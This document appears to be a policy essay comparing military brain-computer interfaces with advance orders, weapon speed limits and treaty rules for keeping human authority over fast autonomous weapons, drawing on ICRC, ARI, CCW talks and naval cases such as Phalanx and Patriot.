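The fear of falling behind is nearly as common. Emanuel and colleagues warned that Chinese research was outpacing uncoordinated American investment. But they admitted that nobody had verified the common American belief that adversaries have fewer ethical qualms about such technology. Much of the evidence they discussed was about individual scientists, including He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in China in 2018. They recommended a worldwide survey of attitudes to test the belief. Two years later, the generals who introduced the British-German paper stated as fact that potential adversaries would not be bound by the same ethical and legal considerations.

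These papers contain little direct evidence of what the Chinese military plans to do with brain interfaces. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science leads China's experiments on human augmentation. Binnendijk and colleagues mention Chinese factories, public transport and military units that use devices to monitor people's mental states, which is different from letting them command machines. They also report that some Chinese scholars expect a "battlefield singularity," a point at which AI-driven operations move faster than human decisions. This is the first premise of the military argument, but the scholars who accept it don't necessarily favor a brain link, since they could just as well conclude that machines should decide.

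This literature cites France and NATO mainly for ethical guidance. Casey and colleagues list a French defense ministry reflection on soldier enhancement among existing ethical frameworks. They add that NATO names biotechnology and human enhancement as one of its nine priority technology areas, which shows interest but gives no date for a brain interface.

A third reason is to lighten workload, which is closer to the concerns behind the military argument. The British and German planners hoped that brain interfaces linked to AI would help commanders cope with the growing flow of data. In *Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium on defense acquisition, the defense technology consultant Samso Pericon argues that autonomous vehicles are multiplying faster than people's capacity to supervise them. The paper proposes software that would detect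 when an operator is overloaded and simplify the display or suggest handing off a task. A lighter workload might improve an officer's judgment, but because overloaded officers can also lose battles, the software would be useful even to a military that didn't care about human authority.

Only Binnendijk and colleagues develop the argument for BCIs as a way to preserve human authority. If AI makes combat too fast for human decisions, they write, a BCI may be "the only way" for people to stay effectively engaged and keep pace with machines. They present this as a possibility that depends on an unproven hypothesis. They later doubt that a decision made so quickly would leave room for reasonable moral judgment.

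The British and German planners also want people to stay involved, but mainly because people are useful. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of an American missile attack was false. Petrov helped by distrusting the machine and holding back, and it is hard to see how a faster link to it would have helped him. Emanuel and colleagues mention human authority as a policy problem. They say that US rules of engagement require a human in the loop for lethal action, a stricter standard than Directive 3000.09 sets, and ask whether one person with a neural link to many weapons would be enough.

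| Source | Main reason | Other reasons | Where human authority comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and colleagues | Better performance in battle | Fear of falling behind China | An open question about the rules for lethal action |
| Binnendijk and colleagues | Faster and better-informed decisions | Lighter workload, control of more machines | A possible reason, which they then qualify |
| UK Ministry of Defence | More combat power from people and machines together | Fear of rivals, lighter workload | People stay for their judgment and adaptability |
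| Casey and colleagues | Soldiers who are more lethal and more likely to survive | Greater resilience | Ethical questions about agency and responsibility |
| Samso Pericon | Good decisions under a heavy workload | An advantage over the enemy | A limit on what brain data may authorize |

Military interest in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) does not show that militaries accept the argument for using them to keep humans in control. An army that wanted only better performance might buy BCIs to speed up its drone crews, then remove the crews once software could do the job better. Only an army that valued human authority for its own sake would then have a reason to keep the crews.

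### The predictions in late 2026

The prediction that specialized operators will use neural implants by 2030 has three to four years left to come true. No armed force appears to have announced that healthy operators use implants for their work. Emanuel and colleagues themselves noted that researchers did not yet know whether implantation was reversible, which matters to pilots who will eventually leave the service. Binnendijk and colleagues reported another forecast, from a laboratory where a person had steered a swarm of drones by brain activity. Its researchers thought the military could use the technology within five to ten years, or between 2025 and 2030 counting from when RAND published the report. In February 2026, Israel's neurotechnology division was still studying how one person could manage a swarm.

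AI has advanced much faster than neural interfaces. The British and German planners expected AI to develop more quickly in the coming decades than in the previous one, and so far they have been right. That strengthens the first step of the military argument, but it also means neural interfaces have to catch up with faster AI than the forecasters had in mind.

Samso Pericon gives a useful account of what was still missing in April 2026. Passive BCIs work under controlled conditions, but they need calibration, their signals vary, and interference can corrupt them. The paper sets out three phases for turning demonstrations into equipment that forces can rely on:

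1. Sensors monitor the operator's workload and fatigue, and must prove reliable despite movement, stress and noise.
2. Software uses those estimates to adjust displays, alerts and task support, and must improve performance without making operators trust it too much.
3. Operators may eventually send intentional signals through the interface, or receive signals in the brain, if the system can resist cyberattack and fail safely.

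The military argument depends on the third phase, because a commander has to be able to send an order. Samso Pericon's roadmap gives no dates and leaves that phase for future exploration. The first phase has yet to pass its test outside the laboratory.

Samso Pericon attributes the gap mostly to "architecture," meaning that nobody has combined the sensors, autonomy, security and rules into one system. That seems to understate the sensors' limitations. The paper's own list of what is missing begins with sensing robust enough for operations, and better integration cannot recover information that the sensors missed. The paper reports no new experiments, so it does not show that the proposed system would close the gap.

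Its rules for testing are more persuasive. Samso Pericon wants developers to compare each brain-based system with ordinary controls, and with software that estimates workload from a person's gaze or behavior. If the brain signals add no measurable benefit, they should be used only for research, training or monitoring. He also says brain data should never directly authorize lethal action. Under that rule, a BCI could still warn that an officer is overloaded, but it couldn't deliver an order to fire, which is what a faster link is supposed to do.

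The forecasts also describe social, practical and biological obstacles. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew survey of 4,726 U.S. adults, in which 69 percent were very or somewhat worried about brain chips that improve concentration and information processing. The group thought the Pentagon should help counter the dystopian image of such technology in films and books. It also asked who would maintain a veteran's implant, and how a soldier with a transmitter in the skull could enter a secure building where phones are banned. The British and German planners identified poor understanding of the human body as the main bottleneck. They expected large gains at low cost from better sleep and nutrition, which would also help a tired commander think clearly.

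Binnendijk and colleagues observed that research on BCIs for combat had come largely from the "push" of new technology, with little demand from troops. To correct this, Casey and colleagues suggest first specifying what soldiers must be able to do, then choosing a device. In their example, "infantry personnel require an exoskeleton" is a poor requirement because it assumes the solution. A good one states how far soldiers must march, what they must carry, and how long they must last without resupply. By the same standard, "commanders need a brain interface" is a poor requirement. A better one might be that the officer at the air base can stop the battery from firing on a friendly aircraft within two seconds of the aircraft appearing on radar. A brain link might meet that requirement, but so might a better alarm, or a rule set before the raid that keeps the battery from firing into the corridor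 where friendly aircraft fly.

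## The case for deciding earlier instead of faster

A rule set before a raid, such as a ban on firing into a friendly flight corridor, takes no time to decide during the raid. The first alternative to neural interfaces extends this idea to whole engagements, with commanders also deciding in advance how long a weapon may fire and when it must stop. The weapon then works as fast as it can within those limits. People keep their authority by setting the limits, without having to match the weapon's speed.

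In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) borrows psychologists' distinction between quick, intuitive judgment and slow, deliberate reasoning. Training can speed up intuitive judgment, up to a point, but Devitt holds that nothing can speed up deliberate reasoning. Devitt acknowledges that the brain may not divide so neatly. The case for deciding earlier needs only the weaker claim that weighing a likely civilian death against a military gain takes longer than a few seconds. If so, a brain link would get an officer's first impression to the weapon sooner, but the officer still wouldn't have time to weigh the decision.

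Speed is also not the only reason militaries want machines that act without constant control. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that radio contact may fail and that there may be more robots than people to steer them. A brain link can't restore contact when a radio is jammed, and a commander who wears one still has only one person's attention to divide among a swarm. Orders given in advance help with lost contact and too few operators as well as with speed.

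### A ship's gun on automatic

Suppose a frigate is escorting a tanker past a hostile coast and will be within range of anti-ship missiles for 40 minutes. The missiles fly at 300 meters per second. The frigate's last defense is an automatic gun that can hit them within two kilometers, a distance they cover in under seven seconds. At 13:30 the captain, the weapons officer and a legal adviser start work on an order for the gun. The settings below are illustrative.

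| Part of the order | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anything approaching faster than 200 meters per second and less than 100 meters above the sea | Excludes helicopters, which are too slow, and airliners, which are too high |
| Area | Within two kilometers, in a 60-degree sector facing the coast | Leaves the gun under manual control in every other direction |
| Duration | 14:00 to 14:40 | Ends the permission automatically |
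| Forbidden effects | No shots toward the tanker or any other vessel within five kilometers | Protects people whom stray rounds could hit |
| Abort conditions | A friendly identification signal, a radar fault or the officer's stop button | Holds fire when something is wrong |

At 14:12 a missile comes over the horizon. The gun tracks it, checks it against the conditions and opens fire at two kilometers without anyone's approval, while the weapons officer watches with a hand near the stop button. At 14:40 the permission expires. The gun keeps tracking, but it cannot fire until someone approves a target. Afterward the crew checks the log for what the gun shot at and nearly shot at, and the captain adjusts the next order.

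Half an hour went into the order, about 270 times as long as anyone would have had to consider the missile itself. But the captain could use that half hour to consider only the kinds of object that might come from that direction in that period, not that particular missile.

Crews already work somewhat like this. The Goalkeeper, a ship's gun from the defense company Thales, can fire autonomously, but van Diggelen and colleagues report that its autonomous mode is only for open water and fast incoming missiles. Falling debris does less harm there, and such missiles are easy to identify.

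Van Diggelen and colleagues call this "prior control." In their view, a machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, but it may not make one. They admit the boundary is blurred. A guided torpedo that hits the ship someone aimed it at is only carrying out a decision. A mine that waits for a certain engine sound is harder to classify, and an unmanned boat ordered to neutralize whatever it judges to be a threat is harder still. The frigate's gun is more like the torpedo, because its conditions for firing are speed, height and bearing, which radar can measure. An order from the captain to shoot at "anything hostile" would have left much of the decision to the software, which would have had to determine what counted as hostile.

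### Writing the order

Devitt models such orders on advance care directives, which patients have used since the 1970s to specify which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. An "advance control directive" would govern an autonomous system during a set period when people cannot intervene. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, including the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, and who is responsible for which functions. The directive would also require records for later review.

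Most of the work comes before anyone signs. A commander rehearses the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, which Devitt calls advance control planning. They slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defense, until people can follow each of its decisions. They speed up a slow one, such as an undersea surveillance vehicle, so that the people watching stay attentive. Other researchers have mostly kept the simulation in real time and changed the display, the division of tasks or the state of the operator's brain. Devitt would adjust the simulation's speed to suit people, whereas supporters of brain links would change how people connect to the machine so that they can keep up with it.

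The medical comparison also gives a standard for judging whether a commander has really decided. A care directive carries more weight when the patient had sustained conversations with well-informed doctors than when there was a single hurried one. By that standard, a captain who signs yesterday's settings without looking at today's shipping has exercised little judgment.

Devitt argues that a justified autonomous weapon should have a directive, but does not claim that any particular one is justified. The less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automated cyber defenses.

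### How much freedom to leave the machine

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) adopt Devitt's phrase but would give the machine more discretion. They start from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, then letting them work out how. A machine would receive the commander's intent in the same way and use "disciplined initiative" to fulfill it. It could also delegate parts of its task to other machines.

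Their fictional example is an evacuation rather than an attack. A soldier is bleeding badly, helicopters cannot get through, and the commander sends the casualty to a field hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly concealed one and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to report with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5 percent to the journey. The trail turns out to be dusty, so the vehicle slows, which adds 2 to 3 percent, and carries on. Then a fallen tree forces a detour of 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report, but its message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message arrives.

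Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as a success, and it probably is for an ambulance, but the same behavior in a weapon would be alarming. The detour broke the 5 percent limit when nobody could be consulted, which is when an advance limit matters most. The Department of Defense's directive requires a weapon in that position to stop or ask for more input. If the frigate's gun could extend its own sector because it had inferred that the captain wanted the ship to survive, the captain's half hour of planning would constrain it very little. Deciding earlier therefore seems to preserve authority over force only if the machine cannot override the limits on force, even if it is free to choose its route or timing.

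### Which decisions to keep for the moment itself

In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University propose instead that AI handle the "speed-bound functions" of sensing, interpreting and carrying out orders. A human would set the intent, the parameters and the criteria for engagement, and would supervise the cycle without being a step in it. The one exception is the decision to use force, which they would leave to a person because handing it to a machine would trade accountability for speed, which they call "an unacceptable exchange."

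They write about cognitive warfare, the contest over what people believe, where a decision can often wait for hours. On the frigate, the exception would defeat the rest of the scheme, because the gun would have to wait for a person before each shot. A supporter of brain links can therefore argue more easily from this proposal than from Devitt's, because it keeps a human decision within a machine-speed process.

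An earlier pair of articles from the same university allows the human role to vary. The second, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), describes five levels of autonomy, from software that sorts data to systems that direct themselves. As autonomy rises, human authority moves into design and policy, and Annett and Giordano concede that deliberation at the point of action is lost. Their remedy, SYNTHComm (Synthesized Command and Control), requires a human checkpoint whenever an operation crosses a set threshold of escalation, along with software whose outputs people can inspect and logs they can audit. Risky operations would get more human involvement, and urgent ones more autonomy with safeguards. A missile attack on a ship is both risky and urgent, and the article does not explain which rule would take precedence.

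### What advance orders miss

At 14:20 a battle-damaged allied jet heads for the frigate. Its identification equipment has failed, and it is flying low at 250 meters per second inside the 60-degree sector. It meets every condition in the captain's order, so the gun will fire on it, even though the captain never wanted that and did not think to forbid it.

The main objection to deciding earlier is that nobody can foresee every case. Devitt accepts much of this objection, citing the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's warning that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force. At Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster. Devitt also reports extensive evidence that care directives, the medical model for control directives, fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly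 and patients cannot imagine every complication. Control directives also lack the doctor or relative who can interpret a care directive at the bedside, leaving interpretation to the machine. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure.

Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* that what commanders observe at the start of a decision cycle may no longer be true by the time anyone acts on it. They add that a slower, more careful process can miss the chance to act altogether.

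Deciding earlier may also blur responsibility. In the first of their two articles, Annett and Giordano warn that when authority shifts to earlier stages, it spreads across designers, commanders and operators, so nobody clearly answers for the result. If the gun shoots down the jet, the captain can blame the identification equipment, its designers can blame the order, and both can blame the officer at the stop button. Devitt proposes writing the lines of responsibility into the directive and tying each use of force to particular people. Hepworth and colleagues rely more on the shared controls of the military unit, which seems a weaker way to assign responsibility.

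People who favor deciding earlier have three replies to the problem of the unforeseen case:

- **Narrow limits.** One-sixth of the compass for 40 minutes is less than half a percent of the directions and hours in a day, so most surprises will happen while the gun is under manual control. Devitt makes a similar point in saying that planners can limit a machine to a subset of functions whose behavior they find acceptable. Narrowness has a price, though, because an enemy who learns the sector can attack from the other side.
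- **Automatic expiry.** An order that lapses after 40 minutes forces the captain to look again before renewing it, which keeps stale information from doing damage for long. It would not have saved the jet, which arrived halfway through.
- **A fallback to no action.** If the gun cannot tell whether a track meets its conditions, it holds fire. This works well for attacks that can wait. It works badly for a ship under fire, where holding back may cost the crew their lives. It also fails when the machine is confident and wrong, since the damaged jet matched the order perfectly.

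Devitt argues that commanders are accountable for what a machine fails to do as well as for what it does. For example, an unmanned vessel might pass a stranded boat full of civilians, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether it should stop to help even if that reveals its position. Having the machine do nothing is also a decision, and the commander has to justify it for each mission.

### What a live link could add

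People have time to think when they write orders in advance, but they lack information that becomes available only during live control, when time is too short. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that the best design will usually move moral decisions as early as possible and keep live control for last-minute adjustments. They do not propose a brain interface, but a supporter could accept their conclusion and argue for using one to make those adjustments. The captain would write the order, the gun would fire within its limits, and an officer who recognized the jet would stop the gun with a brain signal. The link would not need much bandwidth because a "stop" signal carries very little information.

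In this case the officer would not need the link. If the radar picks up the jet at 25 kilometers, the officer has 92 seconds before it comes within range of the gun, which is enough time to press a button. The link matters only when the surprise comes late. Suppose the jet's pilot gets a radio working at the last moment. The officer needs three seconds to hear and understand the call, then 0.6 seconds to stop the gun by hand or 0.1 seconds by brain signal. The link changes the outcome only if the gun is due to fire between 3.1 and 3.6 seconds after the call begins, because neither method is fast enough before then and both are afterward.

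Distance further weakens the case for a brain link. The officer on the frigate is connected to the gun by cable, but a commander directing drones 50 kilometers away depends on radio. Hepworth and colleagues note that direct control requires continuous, high-capacity connections, which an enemy can interfere with. A brain link would not prevent that interference.

Soldiers may want something between advance orders and a live connection. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with robots. Several thought human control was important but did not want to approve many of the robots' actions, which favors advance orders. They also felt less in control when they did not know what a robot out of sight was doing, and they pointed out that missions seldom go to plan. Both points favor some live connection, though a map showing each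 robot's position would address the first. The mission was unarmed and the group was tiny, so the study is weak evidence about missile defense.

Advance orders look better than a neural link if most surprises fall into types that planners can list, the machine reliably detects when it is outside its limits, and holding fire does little harm. They also look better if commanders can predict in tests what the machine will do with their orders. The link looks better if surprises are frequent and come late, officers recognize them when software cannot, and the time left is often too short to respond by hand but long enough to respond with a brain signal.

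A navy could test whether a brain link is useful by running crews through the same simulated raids with an advance order alone, then with a stop button, then with a brain link. If the button prevented nearly all the mistaken shots that the order allowed, the link could add little. The link would be justified if it stopped mistaken shots that the button was too slow to stop, without also stopping the gun when a real missile was approaching.

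## The case for limiting how fast weapons may act

The other main alternative to neural interfaces is to change the weapon, or how people use it, rather than the human. A navy whose crews cannot stop mistaken shots in time, for example, could restrict the gun. Engineers choose how quickly a weapon fires, and commanders choose where and when to switch it on, but neither can do much to shorten the time a person needs to weigh a likely civilian death.

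The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, makes a legal argument for limiting weapons' speed. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that attackers must take every feasible precaution to spare civilians and do everything feasible to call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected. A weapon may act too fast for anyone to call off its attack, but the ICRC does not accept speed as an excuse. If another weapon could have done the job and left time to intervene, the law may require the attacker to use that one.

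This weakens the first step of the military argument, that combat will move too fast for people. Some of the speed comes from weapons that commanders chose themselves, not just from the enemy. The ICRC's reading of the law is also a problem for those who would rather have people make the decisions before an attack. The ICRC argues that instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel continues while the attack is under way.

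### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. Once activated, such a weapon uses sensors to look for a match with a "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The definition covers both landmines and a frigate's automatic gun. In each case the user does not know exactly what will set off a strike, or when. Commanders therefore have to judge, on activation, whether every strike that might follow would be lawful. They can do that only if some limit keeps the number of possibilities small.

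Since adopting its official position in May 2021, the ICRC has asked governments to ban only two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, which would probably include many that use machine learning and some swarms. The second is weapons that target people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it and fire.

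The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons within limits. They could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. A bus carrying troops would not qualify, because it may carry civilians later the same day, although a human could lawfully order a strike on it while the troops were aboard. The ICRC would also limit the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and would keep the weapons away from civilians.

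None of these limits is a maximum speed. The ICRC asks that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time "to the maximum extent feasible", and that the weapon destroy or disable itself where that is not feasible. The frigate's gun could probably meet these limits, since it shoots at missiles over open water. The ICRC says its limits on targets reflect what armed forces already do. That makes them easier to accept, but it also means they would change little about existing missile defenses.

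### Five seconds to decide

*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper by Jacqueline Viteznik for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it and they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The paper also proposes requiring contractors to document, before they win a contract, how their AI fails and where it should not be used.

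ARI bases the five seconds on research into how quickly people take in a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It reports that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture and gain little from extra time after about seven. Judging whether a man on a roof is a fighter or a repairman seems harder than taking in traffic, so five seconds may be too short. ARI writes that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. It presents five seconds as a bare minimum that would not guarantee real oversight.

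The best example in the case for limiting weapon speed suggests that time is only part of the problem. After a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in Iraq in 2003, the Army kept launchers on standby so that crews would have to take a deliberate step before firing. Later a tactical director who intended only to prepare the launchers ordered them to "ready". The system fired automatically and hit another friendly aircraft. The director had either forgotten or never known that it would do this. A five-second pause with a clear warning might have prevented the shot, and so might better training, while a neural interface would have delivered the mistaken order sooner.

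The rule also needs a limit on how many drones one officer may supervise. Suppose 20 attack drones under one officer find 20 targets at the same moment. If the five-second windows run one after another, the last drone waits 100 seconds. If they run at the same time, the officer has a quarter of a second per target, even though every drone complies with the rule. ARI does not specify which arrangement it means.

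Members of Congress have proposed a limit that doesn't specify a number. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) describes H.R. 9729, a bill that three House members from both parties introduced in July. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons. Because of the "or", an officer who merely watches might satisfy the requirement. A separate clause would probably slow attacks more. It would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defense would be exempt here too.

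| Limit | Who proposes it | Effect on a group of attack drones | Does it need a radio link during the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | ICRC | They attack tanks and radars, never people | No |
| Place | ICRC | They operate only where there are no civilians | No, unless civilians may arrive |
| Area and duration | ICRC | They search one valley for 30 minutes, then disarm | No |
| Number of engagements | ICRC | They stop after, say, five strikes | No, if they can keep count |
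| Supervision | ICRC | An operator can call them off | Yes |
| Minimum decision time | ARI | The operator has five seconds before a strike | Yes |
| Second source | H.R. 9729 | The commander confirms each target without AI | Only for targets found after launch |

### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed such rules for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that works by consensus. By the summer of 2026 their experts had a draft that would ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft also called for human judgment and control. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it did not ban targeting people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives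 by nature, as earlier versions had.

Political support looked broad on October 29, when 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16 and ran past its deadline into the early hours of November 21. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), and the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Their talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

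The decision starts work on rules but does not settle what they will contain or whether they will be binding. Any party can still block the result, so none of the limits in the table is secure.

The main military powers disagree about how strictly to regulate autonomous weapons. Before the conference, Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed a timetable for binding rules, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The United States largely prefers that each country set its own controls under existing law. France and Germany joined a coalition of 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not back the call. In 2022, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as, among other things, impossible to stop once started, so the ban would not cover almost any weapon that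 can be switched off.

### The competitive objection

The usual reply to these limits is that a side that waits for people will lose to one that does not. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security site, makes this case at length, starting with Boyd's cycle. According to the article, AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person decides, the cycle runs at "augmented human speed, but human speed nonetheless." An enemy who removes the person would run it orders of magnitude faster.

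The best evidence offered comes from cyber operations. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects one minute by 2028. Even if AI writes a patch in minutes, an attacker may get in while the patch waits for a reviewer.

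Waiting for a human to review targets may not make strikes safer. According to the article, a reviewer who repeats the machine's analysis of a target list would defeat much of the purpose of using AI, while one who skips it could do little beyond catching obvious mistakes. The article cites reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli operators in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, approved targets from an AI system called Lavender that they had no time to verify. Review under those conditions delays strikes without providing the protection it is meant to. It also moves responsibility, according to the article, to the developers, testers and commanders who decided what the system could do.

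This is a serious objection, but the article does not conclude that militaries should always remove the human. Where human review exists only in name, the article says a military can either make the human's role real, by slowing the system or narrowing its scope, or admit that the machine decides and build controls suited to that. The first option is close to what ARI and the ICRC want.

### Where waiting would lose

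The objection is strongest for missile defense and cyber defense, but the proposed limits largely exempt missile defense, and a bad software patch is usually easier to undo than a missile strike. The article's cyber figures are also little help in judging how much a five-second wait would disadvantage a drone crew.

A mandatory five-second wait would make almost no difference to planned strikes, such as a drone flying for 20 minutes to hit an ammunition depot. Waiting is more dangerous against mobile targets. If two tanks meet and one fires two seconds after detecting the other, a tank that has to wait five seconds could be destroyed before it is allowed to fire. The ICRC's limits would let that tank fire automatically if it met the other conditions, since its target is military by nature. ARI's rule would allow this only if firing first counts as "time-critical" defense. If lawyers stretch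 that exemption to cover every dangerous encounter, the rule will mostly restrict strikes that could easily have waited.

As ARI concedes, jamming is the strongest argument against requiring human approval, because a drone that has lost contact would wait forever. The ICRC's limits on targets, area and duration would still work because they are set in advance. An army that fears losing contact therefore has a reason to prefer those limits over a minimum decision time, though it would give up live supervision.

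That leaves some attacks on people, where the limit puts the side that accepts it at a military disadvantage. A soldier who runs between two buildings may be visible for only two seconds, and a weapon that waits will miss. Supporters have to argue that the advantage is worth giving up because these are also the attacks in which a machine is most likely to kill someone who is wounded or surrendering.

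Senator Coons's office (2026), summarizing a Senate bill on military AI, accepts the worry about China and Russia but replies that oversight "is not a brake on adoption." That is plausible for testing, which may make officers more willing to use a system, but it doesn't address the objection that a mandatory wait slows each shot, however many systems the military adopts. ARI gives the better reply that fast weapons can hurt their owners. It reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition program, at first had training images only from the Middle East and was of little use over Ukraine until developers added local ones. An enemy can also fool such software. If a weapon misidentifies friendly vehicles, firing faster destroys more of them before anyone notices.

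### Checking that the enemy complies

Limits are easier to accept if the enemy keeps them too, but some are very hard to verify. The treaty on cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, which an inspector can count. An inspector who examines a drone cannot tell whether its software will require an officer's approval next week, because an update could remove that step overnight. Investigators could find out afterward that a weapon had attacked people or strayed outside its area, but they would struggle to prove that nobody had approved the strike unless the state handed over its logs.

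The ICRC points out that weapons bans have worked best when governments agreed on them before anyone fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers. It also admits that military powers' reluctance to disarm before their rivals do has held back the elimination of landmines. A limit on speed seems closer to a landmine ban, because a faster weapon may decide a battle, whereas armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, since they could still use lasers against equipment.

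A domestic law such as ARI's avoids part of the problem because Congress can inspect American software, but it does not slow Russian or Chinese weapons. A treaty could bind everyone, though it would rely on promises that are hard to check. Governments could most plausibly rely on limits whose violation leaves visible evidence, such as a ban on targeting people.

### Whether a brain link would escape the same pressure

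A neural link keeps a human in the decision without requiring anything of the enemy, which supporters might say favors their approach, but a person with a link is still slower than a machine acting alone. Suppose an officer takes one second to see and judge a target, then 0.6 seconds to approve by hand or 0.1 seconds by brain signal, while an enemy machine completes the whole process in 0.01 seconds. The officer is 1.59 seconds behind without the link and 1.09 seconds behind with it. If militaries must eliminate every delay to compete, they will remove the linked officer too. If they can accept delays of a second or so, an ordinary button may be fast enough, though ARI's five seconds may still be too long.

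If any human delay means losing, as the strong form of the competitive objection holds, then the case for a brain link fails along with the case for speed limits.

Rules could make brain interfaces more or less valuable. If a treaty required human approval but set no minimum time, both sides would compete to have the fastest approvers, and brain interfaces would become more attractive. Under a five-second minimum, a brain interface could not make the weapon fire sooner, but it would give the officer 4.9 seconds to think instead of 4.4.

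## Which military decisions already outrun people

Navies have let machines make some firing decisions since around 1980, because sailors could not make them in time. Advocates of neural interfaces for the military predict that machines will make many more combat decisions for the same reason. In recent wars, the time available for a decision has ranged from about five seconds, when a missile was about to hit a ship, to hours or days, when staff chose targets for a bombing campaign.

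### Five to twenty seconds

On January 30, 2024, a missile fired by the Houthis, the militia that controls much of Yemen, came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) estimates that the missile could have been as little as five seconds from hitting the ship, assuming a speed of about 300 meters per second.

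The Phalanx gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles, then checks whether it has destroyed them, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). Kunstmann's Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025) describes such guns as made for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times." The crew decides whether to switch Phalanx to automatic. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and an operator fires.

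An operator in manual mode might have been fast enough to save the Gravely. Phalanx can reach about three kilometers, so the gun had a little under five seconds between the missile coming into range and the interception. The shells need some of that time to reach the missile, but an alert operator could probably confirm a recommendation in one or two seconds. A missile flying three times as fast would cross the three kilometers in 3.3 seconds, and against several of those at once, a person would be too slow with any interface.

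The Houthis have also fired ballistic missiles at ships, which nobody had done in combat before. Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney told reporters that dealing with one took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was coming toward them and whether they could hit it, and make sure nobody was on deck. Robertson did not say how much of this the ship's computers did. Still, trained people using ordinary controls took part in decisions this fast.

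Some cyber defense decisions are much faster. A firewall blocks hostile traffic in milliseconds under rules that administrators wrote in advance, and nobody could approve each packet of data, even with a brain link. Deciding whether to disconnect an air base's network, or to install a patch that might break it, is slower. If an attacker needs a day to exploit a new flaw, the defenders have hours to respond, and they spend most of that time finding out what the patch would do.

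The historian Lawrence Freedman draws a similar distinction in a foreword to Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie's *Human, Machine, War* (2025). Missile defense suits machines because the problem is fairly narrow and information is plentiful. Many other military problems are complex, and the information about them is unreliable. Air defense can be either kind of problem, depending on what else is in the sky.

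### What the Patriot crews saw in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it can hit friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode.

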